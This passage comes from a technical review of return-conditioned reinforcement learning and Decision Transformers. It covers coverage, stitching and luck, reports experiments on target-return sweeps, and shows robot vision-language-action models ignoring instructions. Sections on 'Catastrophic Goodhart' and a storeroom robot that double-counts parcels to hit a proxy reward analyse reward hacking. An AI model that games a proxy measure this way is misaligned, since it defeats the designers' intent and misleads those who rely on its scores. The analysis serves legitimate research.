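
That probability can shrink exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a deterministic environment. In one example, the agent first chooses between two places. In the rich place, the rewarded action earns 1 point per step, but the data-generating policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the poor place, the rewarded action earns half a point, and the policy takes it 50% of the time. An agent that knows the rewarded actions should go to the rich place.

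The data-generating policy can earn $k$ points by taking the rewarded action $k$ times in the rich place, with probability $0.1^k$, or $2k$ times in the poor place, with probability $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. A return of 2 is therefore about six times as likely to have come from the poor place, and a model given that target usually goes there. Raising the target to 3 makes this worse, because the ratio grows to almost sixteen.

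A target clearly indicates the rich place only if it is above $H/2$, because returns that high are impossible in the poor one. But the data-generating policy earns such a return in at most one episode out of $10^{H/2}$, or one in ten billion when episodes last 20 steps.

Dynamic programming, the basis of most standard reinforcement learning, avoids this problem. It computes the value of each state from the rewards and states that can follow it, so it needs examples of individual steps rather than whole successful episodes. In this environment, a few visits to each place would provide these examples. However, Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe current versions with neural networks as often unstable and hard to debug, and the theory behind them relies on less intuitive assumptions about the network.

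A neural network can also generalise from low returns to high ones, which might reduce the need for coverage. To test this, the researchers simulated a point moving on a plane and trained models on random walks that drifted towards the top right. The goal was a region in the centre, and they scored it with three reward functions:

- With a reward that faded gradually with distance from the goal, the return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as the best dynamic-programming method.
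- With a reward only inside the goal region, they had more trouble.
- With a penalty zone around the goal, they never learned to earn a positive return. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the penalty zone than in the goal itself, so positive returns were very rare in the data.

The designer's choice of reward function thus affects whether the model can learn from the data as well as what the user can request.

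### Why good parts don't combine

The data may also contain every part of the best behaviour even though no one trajectory contains them all. Researchers call combining such parts "stitching". Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a three-state example that is easy to adapt to the storeroom.

In some recorded episodes, the robot starts at the charger. It goes to the parcel shelf half the time and somewhere useless the other half, and it never picks up a parcel when it reaches the shelf. In other episodes, the robot starts at the window, goes to the shelf, picks up a parcel and delivers it for 4 points. A person who read both sets of records could work out that a robot starting at the charger should go to the shelf and then pick up a parcel.

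A return-conditioned model can't infer this. No episode that started at the charger earned 4 points, so the model has no records to draw on for a target of 4 there. With a target of 0, the robot reaches the shelf half the time. The robot has earned nothing by then, so the target is still 0, and the model copies the episodes in which the robot left the parcels alone. To get a delivery, someone would have to raise the target from 0 to 4 at the shelf, which would break the rule that the target changes only by the reward received.

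Even that wouldn't be enough for a Decision Transformer, which also takes earlier steps into account. In its training data, no robot that reached the shelf from the charger went on to deliver anything.

Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer paper gives an apparent counterexample, in which a model trained on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths. Random walks eventually take every path, including the shortest, so conditioning on a target return can recover the shortest path if the data contains enough walks. The charger example differs because no amount of further data from the same two sources would contain the complete route.

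Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested stitching with the moving point, on both a Decision Transformer and a simple network that uses the current state but not earlier ones. At first, the most common behaviour from the start led to a place from which the data included a path to the goal. The simple network succeeded and the Decision Transformer failed completely. When trajectories that led away from the goal were added, the simple network failed too. It had earlier succeeded by following the most common behaviour and had made little use of the target.

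### Repairs, and what they cost

A return contains information about chance events that had not yet happened when the robot chose its action. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove that, whatever the goal's format, a policy of this kind can reliably achieve the goal only if it is independent of the environment's randomness. This means that once the state and action are known, knowing the goal must not help predict what the environment does next. A return of 1 in the gamble fails this test because it reveals that the gamble won.

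Their fix sorts trajectories into clusters that are independent of chance outcomes, then replaces each trajectory's return with its cluster's average return. Suppose the gamble is a ticket whose result becomes visible in the next state. Winning and losing tickets go into one cluster, averaging 0.1, and safe choices go into another, averaging 0.9. The highest available target is now 0.9, which selects the safe action. The same change fixes the example in which no target worked, because the good action's cluster averages 0.9 and the bad action's averages 0.1.

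Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that this method accounts for randomness in the next state but not in the reward. They also point out that two clusters with very different behaviour can have the same average, in which case the model treats them as one and mixes their actions.

Yang and colleagues replace the return with a learned code $z$ that summarises the rest of the trajectory. They require that

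$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \tau_{<t}, s_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \tau_{<t}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

where $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. The mutual information, MI, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The code can therefore describe what the agent will do but may not give away how chance events will turn out. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy conditioned on such a code earns, on average, exactly the return that their method predicts for it. The proof assumes that the data match the environment and that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, they add a penalty to the training loss, which enforces the two conditions only approximately.

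They tested the method on the example in which no target works, using 1,000 samples and several values for the probabilities. The ordinary return-conditioned model chose between the actions at random, while their method came close to the best possible average return.

With this repair, the user can no longer set the target return directly. One additional network proposes codes for the starting state, and another predicts the average return of each. The software picks the code with the highest predicted return. A user could instead pick a code with a predicted return of, say, 8, but would be relying on that prediction to know what the code means. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still doesn't stitch trajectories together.

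Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, address stitching. At every step, their method sets the target to the highest return-to-go in the data for the current state, even if that differs from the previous target minus the reward. In their toy example, the recorded trajectories earn 75, 80 and 81. An ordinary return-conditioned model can earn at most 81, but switching to a different action after the first step earns more.

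In the storeroom, this method raises the target from 0 to 4 when the robot reaches the shelf, and the robot delivers a parcel. But the highest recorded return at the charger is still 0, so the robot goes to the shelf only half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that their extended version, which looks several steps ahead, can find the best policy that the data support. They also prove that the basic version needs an amount of data of the same order as ordinary return conditioning.

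They also state a theorem that the basic version always does at least as well as any target that follows the subtraction rule. This holds in deterministic environments, where an action that once led to the highest recorded return can do so again. They state the theorem without such a restriction, but it needs one of this kind. If the gamble leads to a winning state one time in ten, the highest recorded return is 1. The method sets the target to 1, so the policy gambles every time and averages 0.1, while an ordinary target of 0.9 gives a return of 0.9. A fix for stitching can therefore make the luck problem worse. Because the method always sets the target to the maximum, the user also can no longer request a moderate return.

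### The same formula with sentences

Nothing in the reweighting formula requires the label to be a number. If an annotator watches each trajectory and then writes a sentence $l$ about it, the policy learns

$$\pi(a \mid s, l) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(l \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(l \mid s)}$$

where $P_\beta(l \mid s, a)$ is how likely the annotator was to write $l$ after an episode in which the robot took action $a$ in state $s$. That depends on the annotator's choice of words and also on anything that happened by chance after the action.

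Suppose the dry route to the door takes 14 steps and always works. The wet route takes 8, but the robot skids and gets stuck nine times out of ten. In the data, the robot took each route half the time. When it reached the door by the wet route, the annotators wrote "bring the red parcel to the door in under ten steps". That sentence never fits the dry route, so when a user types it, the robot always takes the wet route and usually gets stuck. The calculation is the same as for a return of 1 in the gamble.

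The sentence "bring the red parcel to the door" does less damage, because it fits every trip on the dry route and one in ten on the wet route. The dry route has weight $0.5 \times 1$ and the wet route $0.5 \times 0.1$, so the robot takes the dry route about 91% of the time. If it had taken the wet route in 90% of the recorded episodes, that figure would drop to about 53%.

By contrast, when someone gives an instruction before the robot moves, all the episodes that follow that instruction get the same label, including those in which the robot got stuck. Luck can't have influenced the wording, so the policy learns $\beta(a \mid s, l)$, which is how the demonstrators responded to the instruction. If they took the dry route when told to bring the red parcel, the policy does too.

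The policy also copies the demonstrators' bad decisions. If demonstrators who heard "in under ten steps" tried the wet route, the policy will try it too, since nothing in this training favours actions that succeed. Designers often address this by keeping only successful demonstrations, as in *CoachSI*, but that makes the outcome part of the label again. If the demonstrators used both routes equally, the successful episodes contain ten trips on the dry route for each lucky one on the wet route, so 91% of them use the dry route, as before. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for copying only the highest-return trajectories as for return conditioning.

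Giving the instruction first isn't always enough. A supervisor might see that the floor has dried and only then say "take the short way". If the robot's camera can't tell wet floors from dry ones, its data will show the short way working every time after that instruction. When another user types the same words on a wet day, the robot will get stuck. The label has to be independent of chance given what the policy can observe, and the supervisor's extra knowledge breaks that condition.

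Conversely, a label written afterwards is harmless if it describes only what the robot did. "Set off across the wet patch" is true of both lucky and unlucky trips, so conditioning on it selects the route without also selecting for good luck. A numerical label, such as the number of left turns the robot made, could be harmless for the same reason. Whether the label is a number or a sentence, the failure comes from conditioning on an outcome that depends partly on chance.

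This matters when vision-language models relabel failed robot attempts. If the tape fell into the bowl by accident, "put the tape in the bowl" still accurately describes the result. A grader that only compares the sentence with the result has no grounds to reject the label, even though the recorded movements may not work a second time.

### Asking for more of a flawed measure

Besides missing its target through luck, a policy can hit the target without doing anything useful if the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want. Suppose a sensor at the storeroom door awards 4 points whenever a parcel passes it, and counts a parcel again if the robot backs out and returns. Delivering the three parcels once each earns 12 points, so only episodes in which a parcel is counted more than once reach 16. A return-conditioned model therefore learns to back out and return when given a target of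 16.

The repairs for luck don't help, because the robot can double-count a parcel at any time. Comparing the achieved return with the target doesn't reveal the problem either, since both are 16.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy $U$ as the sum of the true value $V$ and an error $X$. Their paper is mainly about language models trained against a learned reward, but they also analyse selecting only the cases in which $U$ reaches a threshold $t$. They study how the average true value of those cases, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t]$, changes as $t$ rises. Conditioning on a target return in a deterministic environment is close to this selection, because the model reproduces recorded trajectories that earned the target.

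A high $U$ can come from a high value $V$, a large error $X$, or both. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Kwa and colleagues prove one theorem for each of two cases, and both theorems require $X$ and $V$ to be independent.

In the heavy-tailed case, the average true value returns to $\mathbb{E}[V]$, its level without any selection. This holds when $V$ has a finite mean, $X$ is subexponential, and $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$. Subexponential means, roughly, that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The last condition means that extreme values of $V$ are much rarer than extreme errors.

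In the light-tailed case, the average true value grows without limit. This result requires $P(X > t+1)/P(X > t)$ to go to zero, so that each additional unit of error becomes ever less likely relative to the last. It also requires $V$ to have a finite mean and no upper bound. Normally distributed errors meet the condition on the ratio. Exponentially distributed errors fall under neither theorem because their ratio stays constant.

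To see the difference, suppose the true value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error either has the same distribution or a heavy tail in which the probability of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$. The average true value is then roughly:

| Threshold for the proxy | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

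With normally distributed errors, about half of a high score reflects true value. When errors are heavy-tailed, selecting for higher scores increases true value at first, but beyond some point higher scores go with lower true value. The theorems describe only the limit and don't determine where that point is.

In the storeroom, the true value can't exceed three parcels, so the light-tailed theorem doesn't apply. Any return beyond 12 is error, however that error is distributed.

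The independence condition also matters. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, $V$ is again normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Every distribution has light tails and the error averages zero for every value of $V$, yet very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre cases with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true value. The limit should be 1, because cases near the top of the interval need slightly less error to reach the threshold, but either way the average doesn't grow without bound.

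Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models, networks that score text according to predicted human preferences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers measured only the scores because they could not observe the errors directly, and they expect that error and true value are not independent in practice. They favour this dependence as the explanation for earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which strong optimisation of a reward model lowered the true quality.

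Labels in words can be wrong too. If a labelling model sometimes writes "the red parcel is at the door" when the parcel is only near it, a policy trained on those labels will sometimes stop short of the door. But the share of mistaken examples behind that request stays fixed, because the user can't ask for more than the sentence describes, whereas a user can raise a target return until most of the examples that match it are errors. Experiments are needed to show how models behave when the target exceeds every return in their data.

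## Experiments on whether models deliver the return they are asked for

The most direct test of a return-conditioned model is a sweep, in which researchers run one trained model at many target returns and plot the returns it earns against the targets. The points lie on the diagonal if the model earns the return requested, and form a flat line if changing the target has no effect.

### The first sweeps

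In a 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from the Decision Transformer on Atari games and on simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data. Earned returns rose with requested returns on every task, and the two matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two of the robots, Walker and HalfCheetah. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the model could follow requests for returns higher than that of the best recorded episode. The paper presented these results only as graphs, with no measure of error.

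Most of the later disagreement is about HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Its reward at each step is its forward speed minus a cost for effort, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. D4RL offers three kinds of data for it:

- **Medium:** a million steps from a single, partly trained policy that scores about a third as much as an expert.
- **Medium-replay:** the steps that an agent recorded while it was learning to reach that level, which come from many policies of different skill.
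- **Medium-expert:** the medium data plus a million steps from an expert.

The 2021 graphs for the robots come from medium-replay data.

### Larger gaps in later sweeps

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, wanted one model with adjustable skill, for instance a game opponent that suits both beginners and experts. They found that the Decision Transformer often missed its target by a wide margin. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, ran a finer sweep and found that HalfCheetah hardly responded to the target at all. The three studies differ in several ways:

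| | Chen and colleagues | Tanaka and colleagues | Yang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data | medium-replay | all three kinds | all three kinds |
| Targets | a wide range | seven, from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of recorded returns | one every 100 points, over the same range for all data on a given robot |
| Measure | graph | average absolute error, with the span of the targets set to 100 | root mean squared error, on a scale where an expert scores 100 |
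| Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah: medium-replay | almost perfect match | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| medium | not in the graphs | 36.9 | 29.2 |
| medium-expert | not in the graphs | 17.0 | 19.8 |

The choice of data explains part of the disagreement. On medium-replay data, the error of 7.2 is consistent with the close match reported in 2021. On medium data, the same method fails, with an error of 36.9. A model that ignored the target and always earned a return in the middle of the range would do better, with an average error of 28.6 over seven evenly spaced targets.

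The range of targets explains why the two later studies give such different figures for medium-replay. For HalfCheetah, Yang and Zhang request returns from −280 to 12,135, or roughly 0 to 100 on the expert scale, even from models whose data stop far below that. Such models have to miss the higher targets. Suppose the best score a model can reach is $c$. If it earns $c$ whatever the target, its error over evenly spaced targets is about

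$$\sqrt{\frac{c^3 + (100-c)^3}{300}}$$

If it instead hits every target up to $c$ and gets a return of $c$ for every higher target, only the second term remains, so the error is $\sqrt{(100-c)^3/300}$.

The Decision Transformer's best published score on the medium data is 42.6. The formulas give an error of 29.8 for a model that doesn't respond to the target return and 25.1 for one that responds perfectly up to that score. The reported error is 29.2, close to the figure for no response. On medium-replay, where the best score is 36.6, the figures are 31.8 and 29.1, and the reported error of 30.9 lies between them. These results are therefore weak evidence against the close match between requested and delivered returns that the other two studies found inside the range of the data.

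The results for Pong are harder to reconcile. The 2021 graph shows a nearly perfect match, while Tanaka and colleagues report an error of 20.4 with the same kind of model and the same small sample of recorded play. Averaging may explain part of the gap. The graph shows average returns, whereas they define the error for single episodes, so variation between episodes would raise the error even if the average were correct.

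### Why a model may have no use for the number

Training favours whatever helps the network predict the recorded action. Let $x$ be everything the network already receives, such as the current state and recent steps. With a cross-entropy loss, adding the return-to-go $g$ can lower the best achievable loss by exactly

$$H(a \mid x) - H(a \mid x, g) = \mathrm{MI}(a; g \mid x)$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the action. If this quantity is zero, the fraction in the reweighting formula from the theory of return conditioning equals 1 for every action. Even a perfect predictor then behaves the same at every target.

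The quantity can be small because recorded returns hardly vary, or vary for reasons unrelated to the action. Data from a single policy, such as the medium data, come close to this. It can also be small because the history already contains the information the return would add. Suppose a skilled and a clumsy operator took turns driving the delivery robot. If the last twenty steps follow a straight line to a parcel, they already indicate that the skilled operator was driving, so the return-to-go adds little to the network's prediction.

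Chen and colleagues suggest that past steps help the transformer identify which policy produced the data. Their models depend heavily on that history. Cutting it to a single step reduced the score from 106 to 2.5 in Pong and from 268 to 74 in Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. When the model acts, the history consists of its own moves. A runner that starts fast produces a record of fast running, and the most natural continuation is more fast running, whatever the target.

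Tanaka and colleagues blame the architecture. At each position, a transformer distributes attention weights that add up to 1 over the items it has received. In a Decision Transformer trained on data from Ant, a four-legged robot, the first layer gave most of the weight to states and very little to returns. The effect was visible in the return-to-go, which should be zero at the end of an episode that meets its target. For every target they tried, it fell in almost a straight line to far below zero, so the robot kept earning reward at about the same rate after reaching the target.

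Low attention to the target return could be a result of redundancy as well as a cause of the problem, because training doesn't push a network to attend to an input that doesn't improve its predictions. None of these studies measures how much information the return adds to the history. The repairs test this indirectly, since a better architecture can help only if the data contain the information it needs.

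### Two ways to make the number matter

Tanaka and colleagues separate the returns from the states and actions, and feed them back in through two added components. In the first, each state or action distributes attention over returns alone. The weights still add up to 1, so all of the attention in this component goes to returns. The second uses the return-to-go of the same step to rescale and shift the features of the state or action:

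$$s_j^\sharp = (1 + \gamma_j) \otimes \mathrm{LayerNorm}(s_j) + \beta_j$$

Small networks compute $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ from the return-to-go, and $\otimes$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. BabyAI's network used its instruction in much the same way.

The new model, RADT, reduced the average error by 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on the Atari games. On Ant's medium-replay data, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. Each component helped on its own, but using both worked best. On HalfCheetah's medium data, however, the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that dataset, which fits the redundancy explanation.

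Yang and Zhang change the training objective instead, in a model they call Q-ALIGN DT. They add a critic, a second network whose output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future return after action $a$ in state $s$. During training, the software shifts the target by a random amount $\delta$ and compares the critic's estimates for the two resulting actions, $\hat a$ at the original target and $\hat a^\delta$ at the shifted one. If the higher target produced the action with the lower estimate, the loss grows by

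$$\left| Q(s, \hat a^\delta) - Q(s, \hat a) \right|$$

If the order is right, this term is zero. The usual imitation loss continues to tie the model to the data.

The penalty corrects wrong orderings but does not widen the gap between actions already in the right order. A variant that also rewarded wider gaps made training unstable. The score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on one Hopper dataset and from 95.1 to 14.3 on one Walker dataset.

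Across nine datasets, the average error fell from 21.4 for the Decision Transformer to 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT. Most of the gain came from the penalty, although an added convolution layer, which mixes information from neighbouring steps, also helped. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the error fell from 29.2 to 12.4. By the formula above, a model with Q-ALIGN DT's best score of 65.3 would have an error of 11.8 if it hit every target it could reach, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from targets it can't reach. The penalty also raised the best score from 42.6 to 65.3, which accounts for much of the drop in error.

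The most striking result is on medium-expert data, where the error drops from 19.8 for the Decision Transformer to 1.2 for Q-ALIGN DT. These data come from two policies, one scoring around 43 and the other around 91. A model that copied whichever policy scored closer to the target would have an error of about 19, similar to the Decision Transformer's. Q-ALIGN DT also delivers the returns requested between those two scores.

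Adding a critic doesn't by itself help a model hit its target return. Two earlier methods, QT and QCS, use a critic to push every action towards higher value. They score better than the Decision Transformer when the user wants the maximum, but their average errors in the sweep are 34.2 and 32.8, because pushing towards the maximum regardless of the target makes moderate returns harder to get.

When Yang and Zhang trained the critic first and then froze it, the average error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0, mainly because robots with a low target collapsed in the first few steps and earned almost nothing. A low target doesn't specify whether a runner should move slowly for the whole episode or run well and then fall over, since both can earn little. The working version keeps training the critic on what the policy would do at a raised target, so the critic has better behaviour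 to evaluate.

### Requests above anything in the data

Users often want the best possible performance, so they choose a target at or above the highest return in the data. For their main Atari results, Chen and colleagues set the target by hand, to about the highest recorded return in Breakout and Pong and about five times the highest in Qbert and Seaquest. These higher targets did little to improve scores. In Qbert, the model scored 15.4 with the target, while a network of the same design without any return input scored 17.3. In Seaquest, the scores were 2.5 with the target and 2.1 without. In Breakout, where the target was about the recorded maximum, the return input raised the score from 139 to 268.

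For the robots, the paper mostly uses expert-level target returns. HalfCheetah did better with a target of half the expert level, which the paper attributes to the lower returns in HalfCheetah's data.

A model that responds strongly to the requested return may also break down when that return is unfamiliar. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, RADT had an error of 1.8 when its developers tested it on targets within the range of recorded returns. When Yang and Zhang retrained it and requested returns up to expert level, the error was 50.2, worse than the plain Decision Transformer's 30.9. The error would have been about 26 if RADT had stayed at its best score for every target out of reach, and about 56 if it had earned nothing at those targets. The reported error therefore suggests that its performance nearly collapsed there, although a fault in the retraining could also have produced this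 result.

When a target is higher than every return in the data, no recorded action matches it, so Q-ALIGN DT's imitation loss doesn't apply and only the ordering penalty does. Yang and Zhang prove that the model then picks the action with the highest critic estimate, if the critic is fixed and the data contain every action in every state. The model's performance at such targets therefore depends on the critic's accuracy. The rank correlation between estimated and actual returns was 0.94 on one Hopper dataset, but 0.36 and 0.26 in two mazes with sparse rewards.

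Software can also choose the target. In their small graph example, Chen and colleagues did not want to assume that the user knows the length of the shortest path. They trained the model to predict returns as well as actions, then multiplied its probability for each path length $k$ by a preference for short paths:

$$P(k) \propto P_{\text{model}}(k) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

Here $T$ is the maximum length, 10. The preference weights a two-step path about 58 times as heavily as a five-step path, but any length to which the model gives a probability of zero stays at zero. New combinations of recorded segments made up 15.8% of the resulting paths. The method relies on the model's estimate of what is achievable, and it doesn't solve the problem of luck.

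### When the number means something else

A target return can carry information that the user didn't mean to give. One example is in Dark-Room, a grid world that Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) use in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*. The agent knows its coordinates and has to find an invisible goal, where it earns 1 point per step. The smallest version has 10 by 10 cells and episodes of 100 steps.

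Suppose every episode starts in a corner, and an agent that knows the way to a goal $d$ steps away earns about $100 - d$ points. In records of skilled agents, a return of 95 therefore means that the goal was about 5 steps away, and 85 means about 15. As in the gamble, the return reveals hidden information. A model trained on these records may therefore respond to a target of 85 by heading for one of the four cells at that distance. The user only wanted a high score, and the actual goal may be somewhere else.

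Schmied and colleagues gave each agent 40 episodes to find goals that were absent from training. This requires an agent to remember where it has already looked. A standard Decision Transformer with a high target return and a history of two episodes did not improve from one episode to the next. Their own version, which retrieves relevant stretches of its earlier attempts, came close to the best possible score in the smallest room.

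In HalfCheetah-Vel, the target return fits the task much better. The robot has to run at a requested speed between 0 and 3, and at each step it loses points equal to the gap between its actual and requested speed, plus a penalty for effort. Yang and Zhang used models trained only on ordinary HalfCheetah data, where the reward is roughly the robot's speed, so the return over 1,000 steps is about 1,000 times its average speed, minus the penalty for effort.

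To set the target, they tried 40 values near $1000 \times v$ for the lowest and the highest speed and kept the best value for each. A straight line between the two gave the targets for all other speeds:

$$g(v) = g_{\min} + \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}\,(g_{\max} - g_{\min})$$

Q-ALIGN DT scored −142 over 200 steps, against −765 for the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer did worse than a robot that never moved, which would lose at most 600 points. Among methods trained on the speed task itself, the best score was −39 with short expert demonstrations and −188 without them. Yang and Zhang call the result zero-shot transfer, meaning that the model had no training on the new task. The calibration did need trial runs on that task, though using five values instead of 40 still gave −159.

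Even in this task, the target return doesn't specify how to spread the running over the episode. Running at speed 3 throughout earns about as much as running at 2 for half the episode and at 4 for the rest. Yang and Zhang observed that their model sometimes postponed part of the running, which a 200-step episode doesn't allow.

### Inside a small Decision Transformer

Sweeps show whether behaviour changes with the target, but not how the network produces the change. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph traces this in a model small enough for its internal workings to be analysed. The model acts in a grid with a goal square and randomly moving obstacles. Reaching the goal scores up to 1 point, with less for slower arrivals, while hitting an obstacle or a wall scores −1 and ends the episode. An agent that does neither scores 0.

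The model has one layer with two attention heads, the units that move information between items in the sequence, followed by a small feed-forward network. It receives only the current return-to-go and the current view, with no history that could make the number redundant. Its sweep is S-shaped. The average return matches the target at −1, at 0 and near 1 but not in between, and targets between −1 and 0 never occurred in training. Three behaviours account for the matches:

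| Target | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |

Joseph then disabled one component at a time by replacing its output with its average output. Without one head, the agent walked into obstacles at a target of 0.9. Without the other, it entered the goal from above at a target of −1, which it otherwise avoided. When it approached from the left, the feed-forward network kept it out of the goal. Avoiding the goal therefore looks like one behaviour, but different parts of the network produce it depending on the direction of approach.

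The network computes the action from the position that holds the view, so the target can affect the action only if an attention head carries it there. A higher return-to-go directly favours moving forward over turning right. When the square ahead is empty, the head that prevents collisions attends to the return and transmits this effect. When something is in the way, the head attends to the view, which lowers the score for moving forward. Joseph calls the analysis a proof of concept and does not consider it rigorous evidence. He had removed some standard parts of the architecture to make it easier to analyse.

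A target return also does not specify which behaviour should produce it. Hitting a wall or an obstacle loses 1 point, so an agent with a target of −1 could crash into either. The agent in the table avoids walls at every target and fails by hitting obstacles.

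## Experiments on how models follow instructions and fill their gaps

An instruction swap is the counterpart of a target-return sweep. Researchers leave the scene unchanged, give the policy a different instruction and check whether its behavior changes. If it doesn't, the policy has ignored the instruction. A policy can also follow an instruction and still do something the user didn't want, because the instruction left a gap and the policy filled it badly. Most experiments on ignored instructions use robot policies, while most on gaps use language-model agents that write software or operate a computer.

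### High scores without the instruction

Many of the robot experiments build on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks such as "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". Researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. They fine-tune a pretrained vision-language-action model on demonstrations of these tasks and test it on the same tasks. The best models succeed in more than 95% of attempts.

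Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, repeated this test without giving the models any instruction. They used OpenVLA-OFT and two earlier relatives of π0.7, π0 and π0.5. π0's average success rate fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, but π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 69.1%. On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% without an instruction and 98.4% with one.

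This is possible because most LIBERO scenes have only one task. A policy can therefore infer the task from the camera image, which makes the instruction redundant in the same way that a target return can be. The Goal suite differs in that its ten tasks all share one scene. Without an instruction, a policy can only guess which task the user wants, and both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored about 10% on this suite.

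### New instructions in familiar scenes

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. Each changes one part of the original task: the object to pick up, the place to put it, the description that singles out one of two bowls, or the action (opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl). They checked in the simulator that every new task was feasible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at the new ones. The three other models they tested did worse on both sets, succeeding in between 2.7% and 8.6% of attempts at the new tasks.

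When only the destination changed, π0.5 failed in all 260 attempts. With a new object it succeeded 29.3% of the time, ranging from 0% to 80% across tasks. Hou and Zhao suggest that the model succeeds when the new instruction happens to resemble something from training.

A robot that fails at a new task may have ignored the instruction, or it may have lacked the skill to carry it out. LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that Fang and colleagues built, helps to separate these explanations. It has 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes, and the researchers also recorded how often the robot completed the scene's original task instead:

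| Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In most of their failures, therefore, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 successfully perform the wrong task. In one suite, the researchers also removed the original task's object and kept the new instructions the same. The models' average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. They could already do some of what the user asked, but the presence of the familiar object had caused them to fail.

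### The instruction as a label

In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same three models impossible instructions. In their benchmark, ICBench, the user might ask for a white bowl when the only bowls are black, or tell the robot to put the bottle under the cabinet instead of on top of it. They counted how often the robot completed the original task, so a high score is bad. The three models, three suites and four kinds of contradiction made 36 combinations, and in 31 of them the robot still completed the original task at least 90% of the time.

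Some of these results can be interpreted more charitably. A person who hears "pick up the white bowl" may well assume the speaker misspoke and pick up the black one. The robots in this test also had no way to object, because they could only output motor actions. A charitable interpretation is harder to defend when a robot puts a bottle on top of a cabinet after being told to put it underneath.

The models do respond to some of the words, though. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated the LIBERO instructions into nine languages. Average success fell by 32 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. Poor translation is unlikely to be the cause, because when the researchers translated the instructions back into English, the models' predictions agreed with those for the original instructions 98% to 99% of the time.

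The three studies tested what appear to be the same public models, so their results for the Goal suite can be put side by side:

| Instruction for the Goal tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 98% | 98% |
| English with an impossible detail | 90–98% | 90–94% |
| Another language | 6–15% | 11–17% |
| None | 10% | 10% |

This pattern fits a policy that uses the sentence as a label for one of the tasks it knows. "Put the wine bottle under the cabinet" still contains "wine bottle" and "cabinet", which are enough to pick out a familiar task. A Thai translation contains no familiar words, so the policy has to guess, with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

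An unfamiliar instruction can be worse than no instruction. On the Spatial tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 83% without an instruction but between 49% and 64% with a translated one. The text still affects the model's actions, even when it doesn't help the model choose the right one.

When robots fail at translated instructions, they often do so early in the run. Dong and colleagues examined 100 such failures and looked for the point at which each run became unrecoverable. In 53 runs, the robot was still moving towards its target at that point, and in another 18 it was grasping an object.

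### Paraphrases and irrelevant remarks

If a policy matches sentences to ones it knows, extra words should also cause trouble. Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, tested this with paraphrases written by crowdworkers and with irrelevant remarks placed before or after the command. π0 responded as follows on the Goal tasks:

| Command | Success |
|---|---|
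| Original | 91.5% |
| Human paraphrase | 78.5% |
| With an unrelated remark of 3 to 5 words | 77.9% |
| With a short remark about where another object is | 55.6% |
| With an unrelated remark of 7 to 10 words | 44.8% |

Other models and suites showed the same general pattern, but the size of the drop varied widely. With the longest remarks, π0 lost about 13 percentage points on the Object tasks, while the older OpenVLA model lost 59 on the Goal tasks.

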